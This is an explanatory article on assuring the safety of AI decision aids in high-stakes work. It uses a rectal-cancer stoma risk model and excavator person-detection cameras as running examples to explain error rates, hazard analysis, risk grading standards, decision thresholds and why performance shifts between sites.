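# Safety and assurance of AI-assisted decisions in high-stakes work, from cancer surgery to heavy machinery

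## AI-assisted decisions in the operating theatre and on heavy machines

AI-assisted decision-making uses machine learning to inform, or partly take over, a choice that a surgeon or heavy-equipment operator would otherwise make unaided. Machine learning software derives its rules from examples, such as patient records or labelled camera images, instead of following rules written by a programmer. Some hospitals use it to estimate a patient's risk before a cancer operation. Excavator makers use it to find people in camera images, so that the machine can warn its operator or stop.

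In safety engineering, a hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, such as a worker standing unseen behind an excavator. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, so the worker faces more risk near a machine that swings all day than near one that moves twice a shift. Assurance means gathering evidence and using it to argue that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A contractor who tests a detection camera in rain and at dusk before relying on it is doing a small part of this work.

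### Forms of assistance

The systems differ in how much of the decision they leave to people. A risk prediction made before surgery leaves nearly all of it. *Cancer patients experience fewer complications with help from artificial intelligence* (University of Copenhagen, 2025) describes a Danish tool that uses data from national health registers to sort cancer patients into risk groups. Staff then plan physical training or nutrition to suit each group. Because surgery has not begun, the team has time to question the prediction.

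Software used during an operation has to keep up with the surgeon. *Artificial intelligence in gastrointestinal surgical oncology* (Celotto, Bao and Spolverato, 2026) describes systems that recognise ureters, pelvic nerves and the loose tissue planes along which surgeons try to cut. An overlay marks these on the video screen, and the surgeon decides where to cut. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in cancer surgery* (2026), products on the market only analyse operations afterwards and do simple tasks such as recognising the current phase of an operation. Excavators have a simpler navigation aid, a cab display of digging depth and slope.

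A warning system gives the operator one more thing to attend to. Caterpillar's *People Detection* for excavators uses three cameras that cover up to 270 degrees, so the operator still has to check at least a quarter of the circle by eye and with mirrors. The system detects people up to 9 metres away, draws a red box around each one on the cab display, and sounds more urgent alerts as the person comes nearer, but the operator has to decide how to respond.

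An automatic stop acts before the operator does. Komatsu made one standard on new excavators in Japan in 2020, Tao (2020) reported in *Komatsu integrates automated collision avoidance system as standard in its excavators*. If the system detects a person, it prevents the excavator from starting to travel or swing, and it halts a machine that is already travelling slowly. According to Construction Equipment's *AI, Cameras, and E-Stops*, a newer system from Develon stops swing and travel when someone comes within about 6.5 feet (2 metres), and operators can adjust its sensitivity from the cab.

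Machines that drive themselves while a person supervises, sometimes from a distance, are the furthest along. *Artificial intelligence-based vehicular automation fitted to excavators to automate trenching*, from the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work, examines a kit that turns an ordinary excavator into a trench-digging robot. A trained operator sets where the trench goes, starts the machine, and can take back control at any time. If the cameras detect a pedestrian in the safety zone, the machine pauses. Mines already use self-driving machines on a large scale. Mining Technology counted 3,832 self-driving haul trucks worldwide in July 2025, up from 2,080 a year earlier.

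Risk predictions, image overlays and warnings are forms of decision support, which is software that gives a person information or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. An automatic stop goes further because it overrides the operator for as long as it lasts. Little in surgery is comparable. Celotto and colleagues note that the surgical systems regulators have cleared so far have low levels of autonomy. *Artificial intelligence in cancer surgery* mentions an autonomous gallbladder removal, but it took place on organs outside a body.

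### What the two kinds of work share

Decisions in surgery and on heavy machines are urgent and often irreversible. Nobody can undo a cut nerve or a crushing injury. *Artificial intelligence in cancer surgery* gives this combination as a reason AI has spread more slowly in surgery than in radiology or pathology.

The worst errors are also rare compared with the amount of work done, which makes them hard to study. Moving vehicles kill about 25 workers a year in Great Britain, according to *Application of a risk-based method to evaluate operator visibility*, a study by the national workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Most sites will never see such a death, so a clean record is not enough to show that a site is safe.

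The scene also keeps changing. Tumour growth and scarring blur the anatomical boundaries that an overlay would have to find. *Human Pose Estimation for Real-World Deployment*, a review of software that locates body positions in images, points out that equipment on industrial sites hides parts of workers' bodies, while helmets, dust and shifting light change how workers look.

The differences between the two settings matter just as much when judging safety. A patient can hear the odds, ask questions and refuse, but a labourer walking past an excavator has not agreed to the risk and may not know that a camera is supposed to protect him. A surgical team also decides about a stoma only once per patient, with the notes in front of it, whereas an excavator may swing hundreds of times in a shift. If people enter the danger zone 20 times a shift and the camera misses 1% of them, it will miss an average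 of one person every five shifts on a single machine.

### The temporary stoma

The first running example is an AI that predicts whether a rectal cancer patient needs a temporary stoma. In the usual operation for a tumour in the middle or lower rectum, the surgeon removes the diseased section with the fatty tissue around it and joins the two ends of bowel. If this join (an anastomosis) fails to heal, bowel contents leak into the pelvis. *SELective defunctioning Stoma Approach in low anterior resection for rectal cancer (SELSA)*, the protocol of a Scandinavian trial (Rutegård, Lindsköld and colleagues, 2025), puts the leak rate at 10% within 30 days and 20% within two years. A leak can kill, and survivors may have lasting bowel trouble or a permanent stoma.

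To protect the join while it heals, the surgeon can bring a loop of bowel, usually small intestine, out through an opening in the abdominal wall, called a stoma, so that stool empties into a bag before reaching the join. A second operation is meant to close the stoma, typically three to six months later, but between 18% and 21% of these stomas are never reversed or become permanent within two years. Patients can also lose too much fluid. Vogel, Shinkwin and colleagues (2022) pooled 71 studies in *Overall readmissions and readmissions related to dehydration after creation of an ileostomy* and found that 6% of patients returned to hospital with dehydration within 30 days.

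Hol, Burghgraef and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of a diverting ileostomy in total mesorectal excision*, followed 595 patients at eleven Dutch hospitals. Leaks were about equally common with a stoma (17.3%) and without one (17.8%), but only 29.5% of leaks in the stoma group required another abdominal operation, compared with 76.7% in the group without a stoma. But 45.5% of the stoma group had stoma-related complications within 30 days.

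The comparison was not randomised, and surgeons had given stomas more often to patients at higher risk. About 76% of the stoma group had received radiotherapy, with or without chemotherapy, before surgery, compared with 38% of the others, so the similar leak rates could hide a protective effect. A randomised trial cited in *A risk prediction model for overall and Grade C anastomotic leakage* did find a protective effect in patients with low joins, with leaks in 5.8% of those with a stoma and 16.3% of those without.

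The share of patients who received a stoma ranged from 7% to 83% across the Dutch hospitals. A good prediction of which patients will have a leak could replace some of the habit and preference behind this variation. EMJ's *Machine Learning Optimises Ileostomy Use in Rectal Cancer* reports a randomised trial in which surgeons guided by a model that predicts leaks made fewer stomas.

### The person behind the excavator

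The second running example is a camera system that detects people near an excavator. HSE's *Excavators* describes how these machines kill people. An excavator can hit someone while travelling, particularly in reverse. It can also trap someone against a wall or vehicle when it slews, which means rotating its upper body on its tracks. The bucket can also strike someone or fall. Most of the people killed were working near the excavator, not driving it.

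An excavator's operator often cannot see people nearby, because the machine's body and boom can block up to about half of the direct view from the cab. *Hispanic Scrap Yard Worker Dies When Struck By Material Handler* (2015), an investigation by NIOSH, the US workplace safety research institute, describes a death in South Carolina in 2012. A worker had helped a truck back up towards a material handler, a machine built much like an excavator, and then paused in front of its right-hand track, possibly to smoke. The operator, who could not see him from the cab, put the machine in forward gear and struck him.

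The investigators' first recommendation was to lay out the yard so that people on foot stay clear of machines. They also recommended that employers consider extra mirrors, cameras or proximity warnings. HSE likewise tells sites to keep people out with barriers. A detection camera is a backup for when this separation fails. If the camera can also stop the machine, machine safety standards cover how reliably the stop must work.

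### Measuring the errors

A simple leak score shows how the basic measures work. Rutegård, Hed Myrberg and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an anastomotic risk score*, built it for the SELSA trial. It is an ordinary statistical model and not AI, with three factors: male sex, a body mass index above 30, and radiotherapy before surgery. The researchers flagged a patient when the predicted chance of a leak was above 10%, and compared the flags with the hospital charts of 389 patients. Their published percentages correspond to these counts:

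| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak within 30 days | 15 | 33 | 48 |
| No leak | 59 | 282 | 341 |
| Total | 74 | 315 | 389 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags. Here it flagged 15 of 48 leaks, or 31%, and missed the other 33, a miss rate of 69%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the system does not flag, here 282 of 341, or 83%. It flagged the other 59, a false alarm rate of 17%. On an excavator, a miss means that the system gives no alert when a person is in the danger zone, and a false alarm means that it gives an alert for a traffic cone.

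A surgeon looking at a flag needs a different number, because the surgeon does not yet know who will have a leak. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have a leak, which was 15 of 74, or 20%. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have one, which was 282 of 315, or 89.5%. The leak rate was therefore 10.5% among patients scored as low-risk, less than two percentage points below the 12.3% rate among all patients.

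Predictive value also depends on how common the event is. If an excavator is about to move 1,000 times, and a person is in the way ten of those times, a camera with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag nine of the ten people. It would also raise about 50 false alarms, so only around 15% of its alerts would be real. Construction Equipment's article says that an alert from an AI detection system signals a genuine danger. That is a claim about positive predictive value, but the article gives no figure to support it.

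A model is well calibrated when its predicted risks match the observed frequencies, so that about ten of every hundred patients given a 10% risk have a leak. In the registry data behind the leak score, calibration was good for predicted risks up to 10%, but above 12.5% the model predicted more leaks than occurred. The SELSA protocol lists a leak rate of 5.4% in the registry for patients with one risk point, but 17.7% in a group whose charts researchers had reviewed. The registry is known to miss leaks, which probably explains part of the gap.

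### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct. The leak score classified 297 of the 389 patients correctly, or 76%. Predicting "no leak" for everyone would have been correct for 341 of them, or 88%, but would have found no leaks. When an event is uncommon, accuracy depends mostly on the cases where it doesn't happen. Accuracy also gives a miss the same weight as a false alarm, although a miss may kill someone, while a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary stoma or a few seconds of lost digging.

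Sensitivity and specificity remove that distortion, but they describe just the software's output. The patient is safer only if the surgeon makes a better decision because of that output. Researchers developed the leak score, for example, using only patients who had a stoma, because most patients in the registry did and the few without one were probably a special group. Its record therefore cannot show what would happen to low-risk patients if their surgeons left the stoma out. The SELSA trial is meant to test this.

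Good information does not always improve outcomes. Surgeons can inject a fluorescent dye to check the blood supply to the bowel before they join it, because poor supply is a plausible cause of leaks. But Celotto and colleagues point out that randomised trials have not consistently shown that routine use of the dye reduces leaks. They want models judged by whether they change care "safely and measurably", and single out AID-SURG, a system that guides care around colorectal cancer surgery. Its introduction was associated with fewer major complications and lower costs, though they leave open whether other hospitals would see the same results.

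On an excavator, correctly detecting a person helps only if the machine stops in time. Operators may react slowly to a real alarm after a morning of false ones, and may look over their shoulders less often if they trust the camera. The direct evidence of benefit would be fewer people struck, but a single site has so few of these accidents that a contractor might have to count something more frequent, such as how often a person is inside the danger zone while the machine is moving.

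## Defining the decision, the hazards and the tolerable error rate

Whether a miss rate of 5% or 30% is acceptable depends on what the system is for and what a miss leads to. A safety team therefore starts by writing down the intended use. It then lists the ways the output can fail and the injury each failure could cause. For each injury, it rates the severity, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and the chance that someone catches the error in time. The team can then set a target error rate and compare it with that of surgeons or operators working unaided.

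### Intended use and conditions

A statement of intended use specifies the task, the users, the patients or machines, and the conditions. "Predicts leaks after rectal surgery" is too vague. Rutegård and colleagues' eligibility rules for the Swedish leak score come closer. They include patients under 80 without severe illness whose tumour lies within 12 cm of the anal opening, and exclude emergency operations, previous radiotherapy to the pelvis, and any operation in which the surgeon perforates the bowel or the patient loses at least 500 mL of blood (250 mL in keyhole surgery).

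Nobody knows the blood loss until the operation is under way, so a prediction made the day before is provisional. The stoma AI's intended use should specify that the final decision comes after the surgeon has joined the bowel, when the team can check the exclusions, including blood loss.

For the excavator camera, the statement covers the machine, the area in view, the light and the weather, and must also specify which people the camera has to detect. *Earth-moving machinery* (2025), a draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), separates co-workers, who know the hazards, from bystanders such as children, who may not. A detector trained only on adults in high-visibility vests may well miss a child.

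The intended use must also account for the job. Part 5 of ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* breaks down a 211-second cycle in which an excavator lifts an object, swings it and sets it down. The steps in which workers attach or release the load take about 43% of that time. A system that stopped for anyone near the bucket would make this job impossible, so the statement of intended use must either exclude lifting or specify how the system treats the workers at the load.

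### From a failed output to an injury

An output can be wrong, late, missing or misread. The stoma AI might estimate a 3% risk for a patient whose real risk is 20%, give a correct result after the surgeon has closed the abdomen, or give no result because someone left the patient's weight blank. A surgeon might read "low risk" as "no risk". On the excavator, the camera system might classify a crouching worker as a pile of soil, sound the alert after the swing has begun, or give no alert because mud covers the lens. The operator might hear a real alert and assume it refers to a colleague already in plain view.

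If the risk estimate is too low, the surgeon may leave out a stoma that the patient needed, which can lead to a leak, infection and another operation. If it is too high, the patient may get an unnecessary stoma and its complications. People are more likely to catch some errors than others. A surgeon may question a high score for a slim woman who has had no radiotherapy, but has less reason to question a low one.

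Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) organises this work part by part. For each component, the team writes down how it could fail, why, and what would follow. It then scores severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, commonly from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores to rank the failures. A row for the excavator camera, with invented scores, might look like this:

| Failure | Cause | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
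|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear picture freezes | Stalled processor | Display shows empty ground while a worker walks behind the machine | 10 | 3 | 8 | 240 |

A check that alerts the operator when the picture freezes might cut the detection score to 2 and the product to 60. But a trivial fault with scores of 3, 4 and 5 also has a product of 60, although it could not kill anyone. Teams should therefore consider severity separately before ranking faults by the product.

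FMEA is good at finding ways that parts can fail, and Part 2 of ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* requires it, or an equivalent such as fault-tree analysis, for safety-related hardware. It is weaker at finding cases where every part works as designed and the patient is still harmed. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is meant for such cases. The team names the losses it wants to prevent, then diagrams who controls what and what information each controller receives. For every control action, the team asks when harm could follow from taking the action, not taking it, taking it at the wrong time, or stopping it too soon or too late. Finally, the team works out how each unsafe action could arise.

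A row for the stoma AI could read as follows:

| Control action | When it is unsafe | How it could happen | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon leaves out the stoma | The patient has bled heavily during the operation | The screen still shows the 4% risk calculated the day before, and the model has no input for blood loss | The team confirms blood loss before using the prediction, and the software withdraws it above the limit |

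No component has failed in this row. The model calculated what its designers built it to calculate, and the surgeon read the number correctly. A team that did only an FMEA of the software could easily have missed the problem. STPA takes longer, though, and does not produce a ranking, so a team with a camera to wire up and an operator to support has reason to use both methods.

### How medicine grades risk

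The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, grades medical software by its purpose, using two factors (IMDRF, 2014). The first is the significance of the software's information, which may be used to treat or diagnose, to drive clinical management, or only to inform management. The second is the seriousness of the patient's condition, which may be critical, serious or non-serious.

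Software that treats or diagnoses a critical condition falls in category IV, the highest, according to the grid on the website of the FDA, the US medical device regulator. Each step down in the software's significance or the condition's seriousness lowers the category by one, to a minimum of I. If rectal cancer surgery counts as critical, a stoma AI that drives the surgeon's choice belongs in category III, and one that only informs it belongs in category II.

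A developer could therefore lower the category by choosing a milder verb, even if surgeons followed the prediction almost every time. The grid also leaves out how often the software is wrong. A later document, IMDRF (2025), is more detailed and gives examples that link software features to particular hazards and risks. Legal device classes are separate, and each jurisdiction sets them in its own rules.

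Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, the manufacturer identifies each hazard and the chain of events that could expose a patient to it, then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. For the stoma AI, the likelihood of harm depends on the chance that a surgeon leaves out a stoma because of a falsely low score and the chance that the patient then comes to harm.

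The manufacturer compares each risk estimate with acceptance criteria it set in advance. If the risk is too high, it first tries to change the design, then adds protective measures such as alarms, and relies on warnings and training last. It then weighs the remaining risk against the benefit and keeps collecting evidence after sale. ISO 14971 gives no universal figure for acceptable risk, so two manufacturers can follow the same process and accept different miss rates.

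### How earth-moving machinery grades risk

The ISO 19014 series grades each control function of a machine by what could happen if it failed. The current edition of part 1, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* (2026), replaced the 2018 edition in October 2026. In the 2025 draft, ISO rates the worst credible injury from S0 (first aid only) to S3 (death).

Exposure is the product of three shares: how much of the machine's time is spent on a job, how much of that time a failure would be dangerous, and how much of the dangerous time someone is in the danger zone. The result falls into one of three bands: below 1%, 1% to below 10%, or 10% or more.

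The final draft of part 5 uses an excavator's swing as an example. A blow could kill while the lowest point of the bucket or load is between 1 and 2 metres above the ground, which is 7% of the lifting cycle. For 79% of the cycle it is below 1 metre, and the worst credible result is a severe injury. ISO assumes that someone is within reach 14% of the time when there are co-workers on both sides. For a machine that only lifted, exposure to a fatal blow would therefore be 7% of 14%, or 0.98%, which the standard rounds up to 1%, just enough for the middle band. Exposure to a severe injury would be about 11%, which is in the top band. The designer has to check both because the less severe injury could require the more reliable control.

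The 14% assumes barriers and site rules are in place. For busy construction sites in general, the same document gives 20% to 50%, depending on the task and machine. A contractor should check conditions on its own site before using the 14%.

The last rating, controllability, is how well the operator could still avoid the harm. It depends on whether another control is available, whether the operator knows of the danger, and whether there is time to react. ISO counts a warning towards the operator's awareness only if it shares no components with the system under analysis. An alarm that uses the same camera as the automatic stop does not count, because a frozen picture would disable both.

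Severity, exposure and controllability together give the required performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). Some functions need only ordinary quality management. Part 2 treats these levels as analogous to those in ISO 13849, the general standard for machine safety controls. Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)*, a guide from a sensor maker, lists the rates of dangerous failure behind the levels in the 2006 edition of that standard. The last column below applies them to a fleet of 1,000 machines, each running 2,000 hours a year:

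| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 20 to 200 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 6 to 20 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 to 6 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 to 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 to 0.2 |

Engineers calculate these rates from the expected life of components and the share of faults the system can detect in itself. The calculation does not cover a working camera whose software fails to recognise a crouching worker. In the earlier example, one missed person every five eight-hour shifts is 0.025 misses per hour. If those misses counted as dangerous failures, their rate would be 250 times the upper limit for level a. A high performance level for the stop circuit is therefore weak evidence that the camera will trigger it, and the detector needs its own error target.

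A camera that only warns gets no performance level. The ISO standard excludes cameras and radar that do not affect the machine's motion, and part 1 bars designers from claiming a performance level for a warning indicator. Once the camera can stop the swing, the standard covers both the stop and any control that mutes it, such as a button for lifting work. That control normally needs the same performance level as the stop.

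In medicine, by contrast, software that only informs a surgeon about a critical condition still falls into category II, although it controls nothing. The machinery rule makes sense for hardware reliability, but it leaves a gap when operators come to depend on a warning and stop checking for themselves. A contractor buying a warning-only camera should do its own hazard analysis, because the lack of a required level does not mean the risk is low.

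### The decision threshold

A surgeon needs more than a risk grade to decide what to do about a predicted leak risk of 8%. Someone also has to judge how bad a needless stoma is compared with failing to create one that was needed.

Let p be the chance of a leak if the patient has no stoma. Let H be the harm of a needless stoma, and B the benefit of a stoma to a patient who needed one. Making a stoma brings an average benefit of p × B and an average harm of (1 − p) × H. It is the better choice when

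p × B > (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to p > H/(H + B).

The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published this kind of rule for medical decisions in 1975. If H is 1 and B is 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Among patients with exactly a 5% chance of needing a stoma, surgeons would make 19 needless stomas for every needed one, and the harms and benefits would balance.

B is smaller than the harm of a leak, because a stoma doesn't prevent every leak and is itself a burden to the patient. In the randomised trial cited in *A risk prediction model for overall and Grade C anastomotic leakage*, leaks were about 64% less common with a stoma. If a leak is 31 times as bad as a needless stoma, preventing 64% of that harm is equivalent to avoiding about 20 needless stomas, and subtracting 1 for the burden of the stoma leaves a B of 19. If stomas prevented only half as many leaks,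 B would fall to about 9 and the threshold would double to 10%. People who agree on how much worse a leak is than a needless stoma can therefore still disagree about the threshold if they read the evidence on stomas differently.

Patients also weigh the harms differently. Take three who all have a predicted risk of 8%:

| Patient | H | B | Threshold | Stoma at 8%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the harms as above | 1 | 19 | 5% | Yes |
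| Finds a stoma three times as burdensome | 3 | 17 | 15% | No |
| Would suffer twice as much from a leak | 1 | 39 | 2.5% | Yes |

For the second patient B drops to 17, because the heavier burden also falls on someone who turns out to need the stoma.

Rutegård and colleagues set their 10% cut-off by clinical judgement, allowing for leaks that the registry misses or that occur late. In the formula, a 10% cut-off means that B is nine times H. This ratio is only approximate. The registry misses about 29% of leaks, so a registry risk of 10% is closer to a true risk of 14%. The score is also based on patients who had a stoma, whereas the formula uses the risk without one. When the researchers rebuilt their models on 500 resampled versions of the data, the predictions for individual patients varied widely, so a patient near the cut-off could have fallen on either side of it by chance.

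Stopping the excavator may save a life, and a needless stop wastes a few seconds. If B were 10,000 times H, the machine should stop whenever the chance that a shape is a person exceeded about 0.01%, and it might hardly move. But each false stop also gives the operator another reason to ignore the system or switch it off, so H includes more than the lost seconds. The formula also needs a calibrated probability. A detector's confidence score often isn't calibrated, so engineers first have to check it against how often shapes with that score are actually people.

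The people who bear the harms should have the most say in the weights. For a stoma, that means the patient, once they have discussed the chance that it becomes permanent. A hospital can agree on a default with surgeons and former patients, but the software should show the predicted risk as well as any flag, because a flag alone imposes someone else's weights on every patient.

A worker on foot cannot have that conversation with the operator of each passing excavator. The employer should set the threshold together with workers' representatives, and the operator should not be able to loosen it alone. Operators bear most of the nuisance of false alarms but little of the danger when the system misses someone, so systems that let them adjust the sensitivity from the cab call for caution.

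### Setting the target against the human baseline

Once the weights are agreed, a team can compare the AI with current practice. The Swedish leak score illustrates the arithmetic, but it cannot settle the real choice because all the patients studied had stomas. In the validation group, the score missed 33 of 48 leaks and raised 59 false alarms. With H at 1 and B at 19, following it would cause 33 × 19 + 59, or 686, units of harm. Giving everyone a stoma would cause 341 units, one for each patient who did not need it. The unflagged patients had a leak rate of 10.5%, twice the 5% threshold, so on these weights they should have had stomas too.

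By the same calculation, a model with 59 false alarms would beat giving everyone a stoma only if it missed no more than 14 of the 48 leaks, a miss rate of about 29%. Proving that a model meets this target takes data on many more than 48 leaks. In a hospital where surgeons already choose well who gets a stoma, the model would have to do better than this. Because stoma use varies so widely, each hospital needs to measure its own baseline, using the same definition of a leak and the same weights.

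For the excavator, the comparison is between the operator alone and the operator with the camera. Suppose the operator misses 40% of the people who enter the danger zone and the camera misses 10%. If their errors are independent, the joint miss rate, meaning the share of people whom both miss, is 4%. If dusk and dust hide the same people from both, it could be as high as 10%. If the operator starts to rely on the camera and misses 60%, the joint miss rate rises to 6% even when the errors are independent. The target should therefore apply to the joint miss rate, measured under the light, weather and work conditions specified in the intended use.

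## Why performance changes from one task or site to another

A system's published error rate comes from one set of patients or machines, and the rate elsewhere can be much higher. *From Traditional Risk Factors to Machine Learning Models* (Tsokkou, Konstantinididis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies that used AI to predict complications after bowel cancer surgery. The largest study of bowel leaks, with 1,818 patients, reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.984 in its internal test and 0.703 on outside data. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has a leak than to a randomly chosen patient who does not, so a coin toss would score 0.5. The model ranked nearly every such pair correctly in the internal test but got about three in ten wrong on outside data.

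Part of a drop like this can come from overfitting, where the model learns chance patterns in its training data that would not recur even in new patients at the same hospital. Another part can come from distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on. Tsokkou and colleagues found that many of the studies checked poorly for overfitting, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from overfitting and how much from distribution shift. Distribution shift has several causes, and the remedy depends on the cause.

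### Different inputs and different cases

Anything that alters a model's input can alter its output, even when the patient or worker is the same. In the operating theatre, smoke from a cauterising instrument greys the picture, and blood can make a nerve the same colour as the tissue around it. If an overlay model was trained only on clean footage from one make of camera, its training data has no examples of nerves in those conditions. Numerical inputs can also vary between sites. In the 1,818-patient study, the strongest predictor was blood calcium. Some laboratories report total calcium and others adjust it for albumin, a blood protein, so two hospitals could enter different numbers for the same patient.

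Cameras mounted on machines work in harsh conditions. In its *Human Form Recognition Camera Specification* (2026), the British contractor Balfour Beatty tells suppliers that person-detecting cameras must produce stable images despite vibration, dust, moisture and changing light. Underground mines are also dark. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Underground Miner Detection in Diverse Scenario* (2025) uses thermal cameras, which record heat instead of reflected light. A detector trained on ordinary colour pictures may fail on thermal ones, where a person appears as a bright shape without a visible vest or face.

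Performance also depends on the mix of cases. One leak calculator in Tsokkou and colleagues' review had an AUC of 0.73 across 402 colon cancer patients, but 0.96 among those who had the left side of the colon removed. This subgroup contains few leaks, so chance may explain part of the gap. But a hospital that read only the higher figure would expect too much of the calculator in its other patients.

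For a camera, case mix includes how far away people stand. In a doctoral thesis, Sutjaritvorakul (2024) studied cameras that look down from a crane at its load. Most workers in the training images were very small and stood against a complex background. Detectors can fail when the apparent size of people varies widely, and a detector built for workers a few metres from an excavator would have been trained on few figures that small. Sutjaritvorakul made the camera zoom in automatically, which avoided collecting more images and retraining the model.

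### Different definitions and disputed answers

A model can also appear to get worse at a new site because that site defines the outcome differently. Tsokkou and colleagues found that definitions of a leak varied considerably between studies. In the SELSA protocol, the leak rate doubles between 30 days and two years. A model trained to predict 30-day leaks would therefore predict only about half the leaks that a hospital counted over two years, even if it predicted 30-day leaks as well as before.

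Contractors face the same problem with "incursions", when a person enters a machine's danger zone. Balfour Beatty wants its cameras to record an incursion only when the operator has engaged the safety lever that lets the machine work. The system would still detect a fitter who walks up to a machine with the lever disengaged, but it would not log an incursion. A contractor that logged every detection would report many more incursions from the same behaviour, and a model that predicted one count correctly would be wrong about the other.

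Even when people agree on a definition, they may disagree about whether a particular case meets it. On a scan after rectal surgery, one radiologist might report a pocket of fluid beside the join as a leak, while another reports an abscess without a leak. Records also contain errors. The Swedish registry misses about 29% of leaks, so a perfect model tested against it would appear to raise about 29 false alarms for every 100 patients who had a leak.

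People on construction sites also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Ung, Burlet-Vienney and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation and Adoption of AI-Based Camera Systems for Pedestrian Detection*, interviewed people who work with these cameras in Quebec. Operators objected to alerts that sounded while their machine was stationary. An engineer checking the video would mark such an alert as correct because the camera had detected a real person, but the operator would call it a false alarm. The false alarm rate a supplier reports can therefore be very different from what an operator reports, even if both are honest.

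### Too few examples of the rare event

Models learn least about the cases that matter most, because those cases are rare. Two of the leak studies that Tsokkou and colleagues reviewed had 152 and 256 patients. At a leak rate of 10%, they would contain about 15 and 26 leaks, too few to cover the combinations of age, sex, tumour position and earlier treatment in which a leak can happen. The training data may therefore include only one example of a given combination, or none.

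Engineers who build person detectors can photograph plenty of workers, but most will be upright and safe. According to *A Comprehensive Dataset for Underground Miner Detection in Diverse Scenario*, existing underground datasets are either small or show too little variety in miners' postures and activities. Volunteers can help by crouching or lying down for the camera, but they are unlikely to reproduce the way someone lies after a fall, half covered by loose rock.

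### Shortcuts

Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in its training data, instead of the evidence that should determine the answer. The model can then score well on tests that contain the same coincidence and fail where the feature no longer accompanies the right answer.

*SurgCheck* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that answer questions about pictures of gallbladder operations rely on shortcuts. Existing datasets often ask questions such as "What action is the bipolar performing?" A bipolar instrument uses electric current to seal tissue, and that is usually what it is doing, so a model could guess the answer without looking at the picture. *SurgCheck* pairs each such question with one that does not name the instrument but identifies it by a red box, an arrow, its position in the picture or a phrase such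 as "the tool used by the operator's right hand". The picture and the correct answer stay the same.

They trained five models on the questions that named instruments and tested them on both kinds. Every model did worse when the names were missing, with accuracy falling by between 3.7 and 8 percentage points. They then took one of the five, LLaVA-OneVision, and removed the picture altogether:

| Question | Instrument named, with picture | Instrument named, no picture | Instrument not named, with picture |
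|---|---|---|---|
| What is the instrument doing? | 79.4 | 72.6 | 29.7 |
| What is it acting on? | 52.6 | 47.8 | 36.9 |

For questions about actions, the model lost about 7 points without the picture and about 50 without the instrument's name. Some of the larger loss may have come from unfamiliar wording, because the model had trained only on questions that used the names. But unfamiliar wording cannot explain its score of 72.6 without the picture. The model did seem to use the picture for questions about the relative positions of anatomical structures. It scored 20.3 on these with the picture but without the names, compared with 11.1 with the usual wording and no picture, although both scores are low.

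A person detector on an excavator could learn a similar shortcut from high-visibility vests. If nearly everyone in the training pictures wears one, the detector may rely on the bright fabric, then miss a visitor in a dark coat and mistake a vest hanging on a fence for a person. Testers could adapt the *SurgCheck* method to check for this by photographing the same people in the same places with and without vests and comparing the miss rates.

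### How prevalence changes the meaning of an alarm

Prevalence is the share of cases that are positive, such as the share of patients who have a leak. It can differ between sites even if the cameras, definitions and model are all identical. Suppose a system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and two sites each use it on 2,000 cases:

| | 20% of cases positive | 2.5% of cases positive |
|---|---|---|
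| Real cases | 400 | 50 |
| Real cases flagged | 360 | 45 |
| Harmless cases flagged | 160 | 195 |
| Alarms that are right | 360 of 520 (69%) | 45 of 240 (19%) |
| Unflagged cases that are real | 40 of 1,480 (2.7%) | 5 of 1,760 (0.3%) |

With sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and prevalence p, the positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are right) is

Se × p / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)).

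As the proportion of real cases (p) falls, harmless cases increasingly outnumber real ones, so even a small false alarm rate can make most alarms false. A case that raises no alarm also becomes more likely to be harmless.

Both prevalences are realistic for leaks. Tsokkou and colleagues give a range of 2% to 19%, depending on the tumour's location, the surgical technique and the patients, and up to 24% for cancers low in the rectum. If a hospital moved a model from its rectal cancer patients to low-risk colon operations, surgeons who had learned to trust its flags would find most of them wrong. The same kind of change would occur if an excavator camera were moved from a crowded street job, where someone was in the danger zone during one movement in five, to a quarry where this happened during one movement in 40. The operator would then hear more than four false alarms for every real one.

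A change in prevalence also upsets calibration, and converting risks to odds (the risk divided by one minus the risk) shows by how much. A prevalence of 20% is odds of 0.25, and 2.5% is odds of about 0.026, roughly a tenth as much. If nothing else differs between the hospitals, every patient's odds must be reduced by that factor. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% has odds of 0.43, which fall to 0.044, a risk of about 4%. The 5% threshold worked out earlier for one set of harms would lead to a recommendation for a stoma with the original prediction but not with the corrected one.

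This correction works only if the model's scores for patients with leaks have the same distribution at both hospitals, and likewise for patients without leaks. Often they do not, because a hospital with fewer leaks usually has healthier patients and easier operations, which also changes the model's sensitivity and specificity. A hospital therefore needs some local cases with known outcomes before it can trust a corrected risk.

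### Diagnosing a case and reading an operation

The largest change is a change of task. General AI models have become very good at some medical work, but that doesn't mean they will also understand a surgical operation.

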